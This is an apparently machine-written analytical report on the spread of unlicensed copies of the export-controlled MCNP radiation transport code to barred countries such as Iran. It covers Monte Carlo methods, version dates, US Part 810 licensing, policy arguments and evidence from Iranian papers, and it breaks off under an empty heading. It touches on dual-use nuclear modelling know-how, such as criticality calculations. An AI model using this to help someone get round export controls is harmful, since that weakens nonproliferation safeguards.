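# Unauthorized copies of the MCNP radiation transport code in sanctioned and proliferation-concern states

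## What MCNP is and who may hold it

MCNP (Monte Carlo N-Particle) is a program that simulates how neutrons, photons and other particles travel through matter. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, develops it. Nuclear engineers use it to design shielding and check that stored fuel is safe, and medical physicists use it to calculate radiation doses. The United States controls its export. One office, the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, distributes it outside Los Alamos under licences to named individuals. RSICC may not supply Iranian citizens. Researchers at Iranian universities nonetheless report using MCNP in papers published under their own names in ordinary scientific journals.

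People disagree widely about whether export controls on software achieve anything and whether unauthorized copies of MCNP help anyone build a weapon. Much of the argument depends on details such as which version of the program a paper names and whether a country is under embargo or just missing from a list. The case is also relevant to AI, because a model's weights (the file of numbers learned in training that, with modest software, lets its holder run the model) are similarly easy to copy and hard to recover.

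### How the program works

MCNP is a transport code, a program that calculates how radiation travels through and interacts with matter. Some transport codes divide space, direction and energy into many small boxes and solve an equation for the flow of particles between them. Monte Carlo codes such as MCNP instead follow simulated particles one at a time, use random numbers to determine what happens to each, and count the outcomes. *MCNP and the Monte Carlo Method* (2000), a chapter from a primer on the program, notes that the user never has to write down a transport equation.

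Suppose a beam of neutrons strikes a 15 cm thick slab of shielding head-on, and neutrons travel an average of 5 cm between collisions in that material. The chance that a neutron travels x cm without colliding is e^(−x/5), so the chance that it crosses the whole slab without colliding is e^(−3), or about 5%.

A Monte Carlo code estimates this fraction by random sampling. For each neutron it draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and computes a flight distance of −5 × ln(r) centimetres. A draw of 0.5 gives about 3.5 cm, so that neutron collides inside the slab. A draw of 0.03 gives 17.5 cm, so that neutron passes through. Of 10,000 simulated neutrons, about 498 will cross without a collision. The count varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.0498 × 0.9502), or about 22, which is roughly 4% of the count.

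The relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of neutrons simulated, so a million neutrons, a hundred times the work, reduce it only tenfold, to about 0.4%. Thick shields are even harder to simulate. If the slab were 60 cm thick, only about six neutrons in a million would cross without a collision, and a run of 10,000 would most likely record none. Programs like MCNP therefore include methods that devote extra computing to the rare particles heading the right way, then adjust the count to compensate.

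The formula would have been enough for this toy problem. In a real shield, most neutrons that collide carry on in a new direction with less energy, and some of them still come out of the far side. Some collisions also release gamma rays that the shield must stop. The program must therefore draw more random numbers at every collision to choose which kind of nucleus the neutron hit, what reaction followed and where the products went. This requires a nuclear data library, which contains tables of measured and evaluated reaction probabilities. The library is separate from the program and is not always distributed with it. The MCNP6.2 discs of 2018 included data files, but RSICC ships the newer MCNP6.3.1 without them and has users download them from Los Alamos.

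Most uses of MCNP are mundane. RSICC lists shipping casks, radioactive waste, radiation detectors, medical dose and spacecraft shielding among the subjects its collection covers. Los Alamos National Laboratory has posted ready-made models of parts of the human body for calculating the dose to a particular organ. Specialists who compile nuclear data also run MCNP to test new data libraries.

MCNP is export-controlled because it can model fission chain reactions. When a neutron splits a uranium or plutonium nucleus, more neutrons come out, and the program can follow those through successive generations. The multiplication factor, k, is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the previous one. A chain reaction dies away if k is below 1, holds steady at 1, and grows above 1. Designers of fuel storage racks need to know that k stays safely below 1, and reactor designers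 need to know how to hold it at 1. Weapon designers also need to calculate k, and they can use the same method.

*Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (Valentine, 2023), a set of slides from the Oak Ridge centre, describes nuclear modelling codes as "enabling technologies" with both peaceful and military uses. An outside expert interviewed by FedScoop, a government technology news site, speculated that such a code could in principle help determine the mass and shape of a critical assembly. Timothy Valentine of Oak Ridge replied that the benchmarks RSICC collects (experiments and calculations against which users test a code) apply to nuclear safety and health and not to making improvised devices. That may well be right about the benchmarks, but it doesn't answer the expert's point about the code itself. The expert's point, in turn, leaves open how far calculating k alone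 would help a weapons programme.

### Versions and their dates

In a talk on MCNP's history, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021) traces the program to special-purpose Monte Carlo codes, such as MCS, MCN and MCP, that it wrote for its own work in the 1950s and 1960s. The laboratory combined them into MCNP in 1977 and released MCNP3 to the public through RSICC in 1983.

MCNP4 followed, and its later versions, 4B and 4C, still have their own entries in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Reference Collection*. Development then continued for years on two separate versions, MCNP5 and MCNPX. The laboratory spent several years merging them into MCNP6, according to *The MCNP®6 code* (2025), a review of the past decade's development that also dates the main releases since, except the two newest. The encyclopedia article *Monte Carlo N-Particle Transport Code* dates MCNP6.3.1 to September 2025. Kulesza,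 Adams and colleagues (2026) documented 6.3.2 in May 2026 in *MCNP® Code Version 6.3.2 Theory & User Manual*, although RSICC's front page still lists 6.3.1 as the latest release.

| Version | Date |
|---|---|
| MCNP3 | 1983, first public release |
| MCNP4 (including 4B and 4C) | Between MCNP3 and MCNP5 |
| MCNP5 | Available by September 2004, the date of an early update |
| MCNPX | Alongside MCNP5, until the merger |
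| MCNP6.1 | 2013 |
| MCNP6.1.1beta | 2014 |
| MCNP6.2 | 2018 |
| MCNP6.3 | 2023 |
| MCNP6.3.1 | September 2025 |
| MCNP6.3.2 | Manual dated May 2026 |

The version number of a copy shows the earliest date someone could have obtained it. If a paper accurately reports using MCNP6.2, somebody obtained that copy in 2018 or later. But a paper from last year that names MCNP4C is poor evidence of a recent leak, because the copy may be more than twenty years old.

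### Part 810 and the list of approved destinations

All versions of MCNP, including the oldest, fall under Part 810 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a Department of Energy rule on exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance. Its legal basis is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) explains that the rule identifies activities the Secretary of Energy has "generally authorized", which need no further permission. Exporters must apply for a specific authorization for anything else.

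For most purposes the dividing line is a list called Appendix A. CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 810*, a copy of the list as it stood in January 2026, has 50 entries, including the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chile is listed for only one narrow purpose, and Ukraine has special terms. The U.S. Department of Energy added the Philippines and Singapore in November 2025 and announced in June 2026 that the addition of Thailand had brought the total to 51 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026).

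China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran, Syria, Cuba and North Korea are absent from Appendix A. So are New Zealand, Iceland and Israel, so a country's absence does not necessarily mean it is under suspicion. Below, a "barred country" means a country outside Appendix A whose researchers cannot ordinarily license MCNP, whatever the reason for its absence.

RSICC applies the list to an applicant's citizenship as well as location. The ordinary route is open to US persons and citizens of Appendix A countries, so a Pakistani doctoral student at a German university does not qualify for it, although a German student there does. RSICC offers applicants like the Pakistani student "restricted or cloud access" in limited cases, which it considers individually. With cloud access, the applicant runs MCNP on RSICC's server and never receives a copy.

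The eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* also extends the general authorization to full-time staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency, to exchange programmes approved by the State Department, and to some foreign nationals who work for US employers at licensed nuclear facilities and sign a confidentiality agreement. It also allows help with the operational safety of existing civilian reactors abroad that are under international safeguards, if the Department of Energy approves in writing. Few of these provisions would cover a physicist at a university in a barred country.

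### What the licence allows

An RSICC licence covers one person. RSICC's *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code* lets the licensee use the program only for the purpose stated in the request, and only while employed at the organization named on the form. The licensee may copy it only for backup. RSICC has written the employer and the purpose into its agreements since February 2015. According to Valentine, the same limits applied implicitly before then, which would have made them harder to enforce.

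The licence also covers only one version. RSICC tells operators of shared computing clusters that a user licensed for MCNP5 should not be able to open MCNP6.1. System administrators need licences even if they never run a calculation, because access by an unlicensed person can itself count as an export violation. Nobody may post the software or its manuals on the internet. A licensee who changes employer and wants the program again must first prove they disposed of the old copy, with photographs of the broken DVDs and a signed statement that the software is gone from every computer.

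Applicants give their full name, all their citizenships and an email address at their organization; Gmail addresses are not accepted. They describe in the first person what they intend to calculate, because the regulators want to know this user's plans rather than the employer's general business. Valentine gives criticality safety work on the storage and transport of commercial reactor fuel as one example of an acceptable statement. Applicants must declare any use involving fuel-cycle plants, nuclear ships or space. Providing technology to foreigners for enrichment, reprocessing and certain other activities requires a specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy. RSICC screens the applicant's organization against the government's lists of denied parties. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023 it charged $950 for an ordinary approval and $1,746 for cloud access, while US university nuclear engineering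 programmes paid nothing.

MCNP's source code, which a user can read and change, is harder to get than the executable, the compiled form that a user can only run. US citizens may request either, but RSICC sends only the executable to anyone who gives no reason for needing the source. Requests for source code from anyone who is not a US person go to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* advises non-US citizens to request the executable to avoid the likely delay. Many lawful foreign users therefore have a program they can run but cannot read, and a copy passed on from one of them would have the same limits.

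The licence terms are strict enough that it is easy to hold a copy unlawfully. In this report, an unauthorized copy is one held or used outside the terms of an RSICC licence or a US export authorization, however it was obtained. Examples include a disc smuggled to a sanctioned laboratory, an installation that an engineer in Ohio kept after moving to a new firm, and a copy used by someone who borrowed a postdoc's login. Calling a copy unauthorized does not by itself imply that it was stolen or that it poses a danger.

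### SCALE and the change of 2023

Oak Ridge produces SCALE, a suite of programs that does many of the same jobs as MCNP and for years was easier to obtain. The Department of Energy asserted control over it on 21 February 2023. The NEA Data Bank, an international software library belonging to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, stopped distributing all versions from that date, according to its *SCALE (RSICC-ONLY CCC-834)*. RSICC now handles SCALE under the same restrictions as MCNP.

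RSICC and the Data Bank both date the control of SCALE to February 2023, and Valentine's slides from June 2023 already list it among the controlled codes. Valentine (February 2024) and Valentine (December 2024), slides that Oak Ridge showed to a criticality safety meeting, still describe control as "under consideration", with a formal letter expected shortly, probably because someone carried an old slide forward.

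The Data Bank adds that licences it issued before the change remain valid. A copy of SCALE that no one could order today may therefore have been lawful in 2022, so having the code is weak evidence of unauthorized copying unless one knows when the user got it.

### Embargoed countries and the rest

Some barred countries face a US embargo as well as Part 810, and their researchers are much worse off. RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement*, in a version dated June 2016, prohibits distribution to any company or citizen of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. For other countries outside Appendix A, it states only that the Department of Energy reviews requests and authorizes them where appropriate.

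That list of five is out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which sorts countries into groups for the Commerce Department's export rules, no longer places Sudan in Group E, the group for embargoed countries and those the US government considers supporters of terrorism. The supplement notes that the Treasury maintains a comprehensive embargo against Cuba and Iran. Group E also includes North Korea, which Valentine's slides list among the countries under Treasury sanctions.

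Syria's legal status has changed the most. Cleary Trade Watch's *U.S. Government Removes Syria from List of State Sponsors of Terrorism* (2026) records that the United States ended its comprehensive sanctions in June 2025 and relaxed Commerce Department export controls that September. Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) reports that the State Department rescinded the designation on 24 August 2026. None of this put Syria on Appendix A, so a Syrian researcher still has no ordinary route to MCNP. Syria is no longer embargoed in the way Iran is, but it was when a Syrian paper from, say, 2015 came out.

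China, Russia, India and Pakistan are outside Appendix A but not under a comprehensive embargo. The Commerce Department classifies them differently. China, Russia and Pakistan are in Group D, for countries that raise security or proliferation concerns, and Russia is marked in every column of that group, including the one for arms embargoes. India is not in Group D but in Group A, with countries such as France and Japan. Even so, an Indian citizen who requests MCNP goes through the same process as a Russian citizen.

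This difference affects how to interpret publications that name MCNP. Valentine's slides report that RSICC sent 146 packages to China over roughly a decade, more than it sent to Australia or Finland. The figure covers RSICC's whole collection of over 2,000 packages, so it doesn't show how many of the 146, if any, were MCNP. It shows that lawful supply to a barred country is possible, and a Chinese author who names MCNP could conceivably have a licence. That explanation is almost ruled out for an author in Iran.

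### How many lawful copies there are

*Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024), an Oak Ridge conference paper, reports that RSICC has distributed over 23,000 copies since 2010. About half went to US universities and organizations that RSICC's government sponsors support, and over 22% went to other domestic organizations. More than 27% went to foreign organizations, which works out to over 6,000 copies.

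According to Valentine's slides, the total rose from over 24,000 in June 2023 to over 26,000 in February 2024 and over 28,000 in December 2024. The quarterly figures in the same slides add up to 1,682 copies in fiscal year 2023 and 3,029 in fiscal year 2024. Valentine links rises in demand to new releases and to growing enrolment in nuclear engineering. The total counts copies, and each licence is for one version, so a user who moved from MCNP6.2 to MCNP6.3 counts twice and the number of users must be a good deal smaller. The count also begins in 2010, so it leaves out MCNP3, MCNP4 and the early years of MCNP5.

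Valentine also states that RSICC has distributed over 150,000 software and data packages "without issue". According to the same slides, the FBI, the Department of Energy's inspector general and the US Attorney General's office have used RSICC's licensing records in several investigations of its customers, so some customers have come under suspicion. "Without issue" may mean that RSICC followed its own procedures each time, which would cover who received a package but not where the files went next.

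## Three views of what the spread of copies means

If copies of MCNP have spread beyond what the licences allow, as the papers from Iran suggest, there are at least three ways to respond. One is to treat the spread as a failure of nonproliferation policy and tighten the controls. Another is to conclude that nobody could have contained a program with thousands of lawful users, so the controls mostly inconvenience honest people. A third is to accept that copies will leak but keep the controls, because they slow some users down, leave them with a worse tool or expose what they are doing.

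Few people have argued any of these positions about MCNP specifically. Most published arguments concern unclassified nuclear technology in general, equipment, or Iranian research, and they need some adapting to apply to MCNP.

### The case for tighter control

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear weapons programmes, makes the most serious accusation. In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) examined 157 Iranian academic papers and argued that Iran is improving its ability to build a weapon under academic cover. In papers on neutron calculations, they found MCNP and its variants more often than any other code.

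Gorwitz and colleagues use Section T of the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers as their benchmark. In that section, Iran promised to refrain from "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". They acknowledge that MCNP has many civilian uses and that Western universities use it widely. They argue that it can still fall under Section T because it can model weapon effects, meaning what a nuclear detonation does to its surroundings. This use is different from designing the weapon. They concede that nobody seriously implemented Section T and that some of its designers thought it unverifiable.

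Their argument concerns people as much as software. A weapons programme can give parts of its calculations to universities, where researchers publish innocent-looking results and become skilled at the work. They cite a document, revealed by the *Times* of London in 2009, that described a plan to hire graduate students for some neutron calculations without necessarily telling them the purpose. They argue that this creates a pool of specialists on "hot standby" who would shorten the time Iran needed if its leaders decided to build a weapon. On this view, a researcher could add to the country's weapons capability by writing an entirely civilian paper.

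An older argument concerns the US government's own conduct. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Energy Department was giving unclassified codes and reports to countries it considered sensitive. The department's software centre held about 1,460 codes and made about 870 of them available to those countries once they were two years old, a delay meant to give American companies a head start. The centre referred requests from sensitive countries for security review, but the weapons laboratories often bypassed the centre. An official at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, estimated that it wrote about a hundred codes a year, but the centre received 16 from Sandia in fiscal year 1987.

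GAO also objected that a private company needed permission to export the kind of information that the department could give away. GAO believed that careful limits would do little harm to American science or the US nuclear programme, although it did not estimate that harm. It could not determine whether any country had used the information to develop weapons.

Officials today give a similar reason for control. Valentine describes software as a technology that can aid proliferation. The Energy Department's decision to bring SCALE under Part 810 in 2023 is the clearest recent case of officials extending control to another code, but RSICC's announcement lists the new restrictions without giving a reason.

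Put together, the argument runs:

1. A weapons programme needs to calculate how neutrons multiply, and MCNP is a good tool for that.
2. Researchers who use MCNP gain skills and results that a weapons programme can draw on, even if their own projects are civilian.
3. Stricter licensing or enforcement would keep some copies away from such researchers.
4. The extra cost to lawful users would be small compared with the risk.
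5. Therefore the United States should tighten control of MCNP.

The third premise has the least support. In 1989, GAO criticized the department for selling codes abroad and letting its laboratories mail them out without keeping records. Much of what the auditors wanted is now in place. RSICC is the only distributor of MCNP outside Los Alamos, and it reviews every request and records every recipient. GAO lists all four of its recommendations as implemented, although the department had only agreed to consider one of them, an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone who cites the 1989 report today has to explain what further control would achieve. Such control could include auditing licensees or moving more foreign users to RSICC's server. In its own summary, the Institute accuses Iran of breaking a commitment and proposes no change to MCNP licences. No one appears to be publicly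 advocating tighter licences in response to copies reaching Iran.

### The case that control mainly burdens honest users

In August 1987 the acting head of Defense Programs, the part of the Energy Department that oversaw the weapons laboratories, ordered a study of how well the department protected its technology. The study, published in March 1988 as *Technology Security*, concluded that "total control does not appear to be feasible or desirable," according to GAO. The volume of material helps explain this conclusion. A separate study by Sandia found that Los Alamos received up to 250 requests a week for information that might be export-controlled, and Defense Programs estimated that several thousand of the department's documents each year could meet the criteria for export control.

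The 1988 study rejected total control but argued for more control than the department had. It found that significant leaks persisted, and the same list of findings called for a coherent programme to control militarily critical documents and for better guidance to the laboratories. The study also covered unclassified technology in general, whereas MCNP is a single program with a single distributor, which ought to be easier to protect than thousands of reports.

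RSICC has sent over 6,000 copies of MCNP to foreign organizations since 2010. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up in a barred country, the chance of at least one leak would be about 99.75% (1 − 0.999^6000). One leak may be enough for the program to spread, since whoever receives it can copy it again.

But if p is one in ten thousand, the chance of no leak rises to about 55%. These rates are invented, and nobody has published a real one. They show that whether the claim "it can't be contained" is true depends on the leak rate. If the rate is high, even a tenfold reduction may not prevent a leak, but over some range it would make a large difference. Copies that leaked years ago are a separate problem, because better licensing can't recover them.

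The other half of the argument is that export controls burden users. Niichel and Chatzidakis, two engineers at Purdue University, wrote in *Open-Source Optimization of Hybrid Monte-Carlo Methods for Fast Response Modeling* (2024) that software from Oak Ridge takes several months to arrive and that export controls prevent some people from applying because of their nationality. They gave this as one reason for writing their own program to simulate gamma-ray detectors. They blamed understaffing at Oak Ridge as well as the export rules, so hiring more staff might reduce the delay. Their other complaints, that MCNP is hard to learn and needs a lot of computing, are unrelated to licensing.

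Los Alamos National Laboratory acknowledges that some students have trouble getting the code for their coursework, but says a properly prepared university request typically takes two weeks. The instructor must write a detailed statement of what the students will calculate; a copy of the course description isn't enough. Requests peak in late August and early September. Both figures could be right, since the two weeks applies to well-organized student requests and the Purdue authors don't say what kind of request took months. RSICC now delivers its packages by download, which eliminates mailing time but doesn't change the review.

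RSICC (2025) told specialists in the government's Nuclear Criticality Safety Program that the export rules have limited impact on users in their community. That is easy to believe, because the programme's members are among the users least likely to have trouble. The programme is one of RSICC's sponsors, and people who do criticality safety analyses for the US government pay no fee.

Users elsewhere face more requirements. A university that installs MCNP on a shared cluster must name someone to oversee its use, check each user's licence and send RSICC a list of users by the end of November each year. A researcher who works at sites in two countries needs a multi-organization licence and pays a fee for each site. RSICC refuses this licence to anyone with any citizenship outside Appendix A, so a physicist with both British and New Zealand citizenship cannot get one. According to RSICC's export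 agreement, Energy Department policy is to review requests from foreigners from countries outside Appendix A for every code in the collection, not only those under Part 810.

Another complaint is that the control hampers nonproliferation work itself. Inspectors can estimate how much plutonium an object contains by counting neutrons that arrive in groups. The established tool for simulating these measurements is a modified version of MCNP, so anyone who wants to reproduce a result with it needs an MCNP licence. Fichtlscherer (2026) argues in *PyNMC* that this hinders the transparent and reproducible work that arms control requires, and has released an open-source alternative. The argument has some force because Russia and China are both outside Appendix A. If either negotiated a warhead treaty with the United States, its specialists could not ordinarily rerun the American calculations.

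At least part of the open-source movement in this field began for reasons other than export control. Its best-known product is the transport code OpenMC, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started in order to develop methods for future supercomputers, according to Romano, Horelik and colleagues (2014) in *OpenMC*. They chose a licence that lets anyone copy, change or sell the program, and said this would allow wider collaboration. Their paper does not mention export control. Open Source For You's *OpenMC Powers Argonne and MIT Research* (2026) likewise credits the open model with faster peer review and easier collaboration between institutions.

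OpenMC also helps the case against control because the Energy Department, which restricts MCNP, helped to pay for it. Romano and colleagues acknowledged support from several of the department's programmes, including a fellowship sponsored by its Naval Reactors division. The department's support for a freely downloadable program that does some of the same work as MCNP weakens the argument that the methods themselves need protecting, though it doesn't show that the two programs are equally useful.

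Another argument is that denying MCNP to engineers in barred countries could make accidents more likely. These countries have reactors too, and MCNP is a well-tested, standard tool for checking shielding and stored fuel. Part 810 partly reflects this concern, since it allows help with the operational safety of some foreign reactors. No one seems to have made this argument publicly about MCNP.

The full position is then:

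1. With so many lawful copies in circulation, some will reach barred countries under any rules that leave the program widely usable.
2. A user there who wants a weapon will therefore get MCNP, or something good enough.
3. People who obey the rules bear the delays, paperwork and exclusions.
4. So control of MCNP does more harm than good.

None of these sources argues for releasing MCNP from control altogether, and nobody else appears to have published that argument. The Purdue researchers and Fichtlscherer responded to the restrictions by writing other software.

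### The case for keeping a control that leaks

The best developed defence of imperfect controls comes from people who have worked to keep equipment out of weapons programmes. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Atomic Archive* reports the findings of five former officials, inspectors and sanctions experts who met in 2019 and 2021 to discuss the documents that Israel took from a Tehran storage building in 2018. The documents describe Iran's nuclear weapons programme of 1999 to 2003.

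The group concluded that export controls had slowed the programme but not stopped it, and that they cannot stop a determined country. It thought controls could reasonably be expected to make procurement slower and more expensive, show outsiders what a programme is trying to buy and how, and force buyers into conduct that serves as warning and evidence. The Wisconsin Project panel believed that all of this had happened with Iran, but admitted that judging how much the controls had contributed took some speculation.

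The panel compared controls to trip wires because a buyer may get past some of them but runs a substantial risk of setting off at least one. For equipment, this risk grows with each purchase. If a programme needs 20 controlled parts and each purchase has a 10% chance of detection, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

Software is different because a programme that gets one copy of MCNP can make as many more as it likes. It has to evade detection only once, so with the same odds the chance of an alarm is only 10%. The panel was discussing goods and foreign experts, and nobody appears to have published its argument as a defence of controls on MCNP. The lower chance of detection is a good reason for caution about applying the argument to the code.

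Some features of MCNP narrow the gap. Los Alamos keeps releasing new versions, so anyone who wants the latest has to obtain it each time. The source code is also harder to get than the executable. RSICC does not publish its reasons, but officials at Sandia and Los Alamos gave a plausible one in the 1980s, when they told GAO that knowledgeable people with the source code for some laboratory codes could adapt them to weapons work with minimal effort. Gorwitz and colleagues similarly report that Iran's ability to modify open-source codes has shortened and improved its simulation work. If so, withholding the source code has some value, because it keeps unauthorized users from altering the program. RSICC recommends that cluster operators delete the source code after installing the program, presumably for the same reason.

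Hosted access goes further, because the user never has a copy to pass on. Users approved only for RSICC's own server may not use its software on any other server. Valentine presents the server mainly as a way to help people who would otherwise have no access, and to support international projects such as ITER, the fusion reactor in France. The security benefit is a natural inference, since RSICC can end a user's access by closing the account but cannot recall a copy it has already distributed.

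Controls can also produce information. Valentine says that RSICC keeps records so that the government can monitor the use of American nuclear technology. GAO suggested in 1989 that a log of foreign requests could help specialists work out what a weapons programme needed. Both depend on people asking permission, which people with unauthorized copies have no reason to do. They expose themselves instead by naming MCNP in their papers. The control makes an Iranian author's use of MCNP notable, but the calculations in the paper would be just as informative if anyone could download the code.

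This gives an argument with more modest aims:

1. Some determined users will obtain MCNP whatever the rules are.
2. Because of the rules, many of them will get it later, or in an older version, or without the source code.
3. Some will also reveal their activities while obtaining or using it.
4. These effects are worth more than the burden on lawful users.
5. Therefore the control is worth keeping even though it leaks.

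The value of delaying access to software depends on what else is holding up the weapons programme. The Wisconsin Project panel noted that specialists have long considered enriched uranium or plutonium the hardest part of a weapon to obtain. If a country needs years to produce the material, a six-month delay in getting software may not delay the weapon at all. The panel also warned against assuming that countries produce the material before they design the weapon, and Iran worked on weapon design while its production of material was still at an early stage. Finishing the modelling early would then save time later, which also worries the Institute.

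People can accept that controls leak and still want to change them. The same panel recommended broadening them, along with more diplomacy and interception of shipments. Someone could reasonably believe that the spread of MCNP was inevitable, that the control still helps and that it should be stricter for source code and looser for students.

### Four questions that divide them

The disagreement turns on four questions, and the answers could differ between countries and versions of the code.

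All three arguments assume that many of the copies are unauthorized. A paper from a barred country is weaker evidence of a leak if its author might have had a licence or used a hosted copy. If most users had lawful access, the failure that needs correcting would be smaller, and critics of the control would lose their main evidence that it doesn't work.

Whether anyone could have prevented the spread depends on how the copies got out. Audits and hosted access might reduce unauthorized copying if most copies come from licensees who ignore the terms. If the copies descend from a few discs that got out decades ago, tightening the rules today would affect only newer versions.

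The case for keeping a leaky control depends on unlicensed users lacking something that matters, such as the source code, recent versions, nuclear data or expert help. If they had all of these, or an open-source program that did the job equally well, the control would deprive them of very little and would mainly burden the people who follow the rules.

**Have the copies helped weapons work?** The more they have contributed, the greater the burden on students that could be justified. The published evidence is difficult to interpret. VOA (2024), the US government's international broadcaster, reported that David Albright, who co-wrote the Institute's report, found it "not obvious" from the Iranian modelling papers that the researchers were working on weapons codes. He thought they were probably hiding that purpose, because secret Iranian documents he had studied earlier showed a pattern of deception.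 That pattern is a reason for suspicion, but a paper written as cover could look exactly like one about an ordinary reactor problem.

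## What papers from barred countries show about who has MCNP

Researchers in Iran have named MCNP in published papers since at least 1997. These papers are the best public evidence that the program has spread beyond its licences. A paper that names MCNP shows that somebody ran the program, or at least that the authors thought so. It rarely shows whose copy was used, and in some countries a lawful copy is quite possible.

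### Iran from 1997 to 2024

Gorwitz, one of the three people who wrote the Institute's report on Section T, had been collecting Iranian nuclear papers long before it. His *Iranian Dual-Use Science and Technology Bibliography* (2010) lists work he found in Iranian databases, in INIS (the International Atomic Energy Agency's index of nuclear literature) and in ScienceDirect, a commercial collection of journals. Most entries give only authors, a title and a date. The first entry with MCNP in its title is a 1999 article about a borehole instrument that sends neutrons into the surrounding rock and identifies elements from the gamma rays that come back. M. Sohrabpour and three colleagues compared the instrument's measurements with an MCNP simulation.

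A list of titles doesn't identify papers that used MCNP without naming it in the title. In *Iran's Lithium-6 Research* (2023), Gorwitz quoted the abstract of a 1997 talk at Iran's annual physics conference. R. Koohi-Fayegh of Ferdowsi University in Mashhad and two colleagues had compared neutron measurements with calculations using "the complicated MCNP code". The 2010 bibliography includes the talk, but nothing in its title suggests MCNP.

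The earliest of these papers to name a version dates from February 2002. In it, A. A. Salehi, who later headed the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, and his coauthors N. Vosoughi and M. Shahriari used MCNP-4B to check their answers from a new set of neutron equations, simplified by giving every neutron the same energy. MCNP4C appears in a 2004 article on the radiation from a laboratory neutron source and in a 2007 paper on medical X-rays for a conference in Honolulu, so its users do not seem to have been hiding it from Americans.

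Medical physicists in Tehran compared several versions of MCNP. Nedaie, Shariary and colleagues (2005), in *Comparison of MCNP4C, 4B and 4A Monte Carlo codes*, used all three versions to calculate the dose that an electron beam delivers in radiotherapy. Nedaie, Mosleh-Shirazi and colleagues (2006) added MCNPX and MCNP5 to the comparison in *Assessment of different MCNP Monte Carlo codes in electron absorbed dose*.

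In the footnotes of the Institute's report, Gorwitz and colleagues cite several papers from later years. A 2019 conference paper used MCNPX 2.7.0 to model a mock-up of a reactor core. A 2020 paper from Imam Hussein University examined how far beta particles penetrate silicon, and a 2021 paper from Islamic Azad University described software that runs MCNPX automatically to extract reaction probabilities. A 2022 study looked at protecting a patient's heart and lungs during radiotherapy for breast cancer. Gorwitz and colleagues also report that researchers used a modified version of MCNPX for another 2020 paper. If so, somebody may have had the source code, although "modified" could mean something less than changing it.

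Shielding is a common subject. *Characterization of a new shielding rubber for use in neutron–gamma mixed fields* (Salimi, Ghal-Eh and Asadi Amirabadi, 2018) used MCNPX 2.6 to calculate how much boron carbide to add to a rubber that also contained tungsten. *Design and Optimization of A Shield for Am-Be Source* (Nasri Nasrabadi, Forouharmajd and Nasri Nasrabadi), from two universities in Isfahan, used MCNPX to design protection for people who work near a neutron source. *Developing a hybrid neutron and gamma shield for the californium-252 source* (2024, in Persian) and *Assessment of shielding performance of nitrile butadiene rubber through simulation and experiments* (Gholamzadeh, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) are on similar topics.

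| Year | Version named | Authors' institutions, where known | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | None | Ferdowsi University | Neutron measurements | Gorwitz |
| 1999 | None | | Borehole instrument | Gorwitz |
| 2002 | MCNP-4B | | Test of new neutron equations | Gorwitz |
| 2004 | MCNP4C | Institute of Applied Physics (one author) | Laboratory neutron source | Gorwitz |
| 2006 | MCNP 4A, 4B, 4C, X and 5 | Three Iranian universities; two authors also at a British hospital and institute | Radiotherapy dose | Nedaie and colleagues |
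| 2018 | MCNPX 2.6 | | Rubber shielding | Salimi and colleagues |
| 2019 | MCNPX 2.7.0 | | Mock-up of a reactor core | Gorwitz and colleagues |
| 2021 | MCNPX | Islamic Azad University | Extracting reaction probabilities | Gorwitz and colleagues |
| 2024 | MCNPX 2.6 | Nuclear Science and Technology Research Institute | Rubber shielding | Gholamzadeh and colleagues |

The authors come from at least nine Iranian universities and institutes, including medical schools and a branch of the country's atomic energy organization. None of the papers above names MCNP6, which came out in 2013, but the papers are too few and too haphazardly selected to show that nobody in Iran has it.

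### Why there is no count by country

Nobody appears to have published a count of MCNP papers by country. The nearest thing is a comparison of codes in *Geant4 Silver Anniversary* (2023), a paper about Geant4, a transport code popular with particle physicists. It uses Web of Science, a large citation database, to count citations of the journal article that users of each code are asked to cite. Geant4's article had 16,023 citations by 14 September 2023, far more than any of the others.

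That method would work badly for Iran. The comparison counts citations to an article about MCNP6, whereas Gholamzadeh and colleagues used MCNPX and cited its 2008 manual. According to *Geant4* (2024), manuals were for a long time the only publications about most of these codes. Many physicists also leave out the citation because they think of a code as a tool with no scientific interest of its own. Counting citations to the MCNP6 article would therefore miss users of older versions, who are probably more common in embargoed countries.

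*Scientometrics in the Field of Nuclear Science in Iran* reports 6,155 Iranian documents on nuclear science in Web of Science from 1990 to May 2021. This total covers all subjects and methods, so it doesn't show what fraction used MCNP.

The Institute's 157 papers don't supply the missing information either. Gorwitz and colleagues picked them out of several hundred because they discussed weapons-related technology, with an emphasis on computer modelling. A sample chosen this way is poor evidence about Iranian physics in general.

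A better count would come from searching the full text of papers for the code's name, sorting the results by the authors' addresses, and then reading each paper to see whether the authors ran MCNP or only mentioned it. It would also help to count laboratories separately from papers, because a department can use one copy for twenty years.

### Other explanations for a paper that names MCNP

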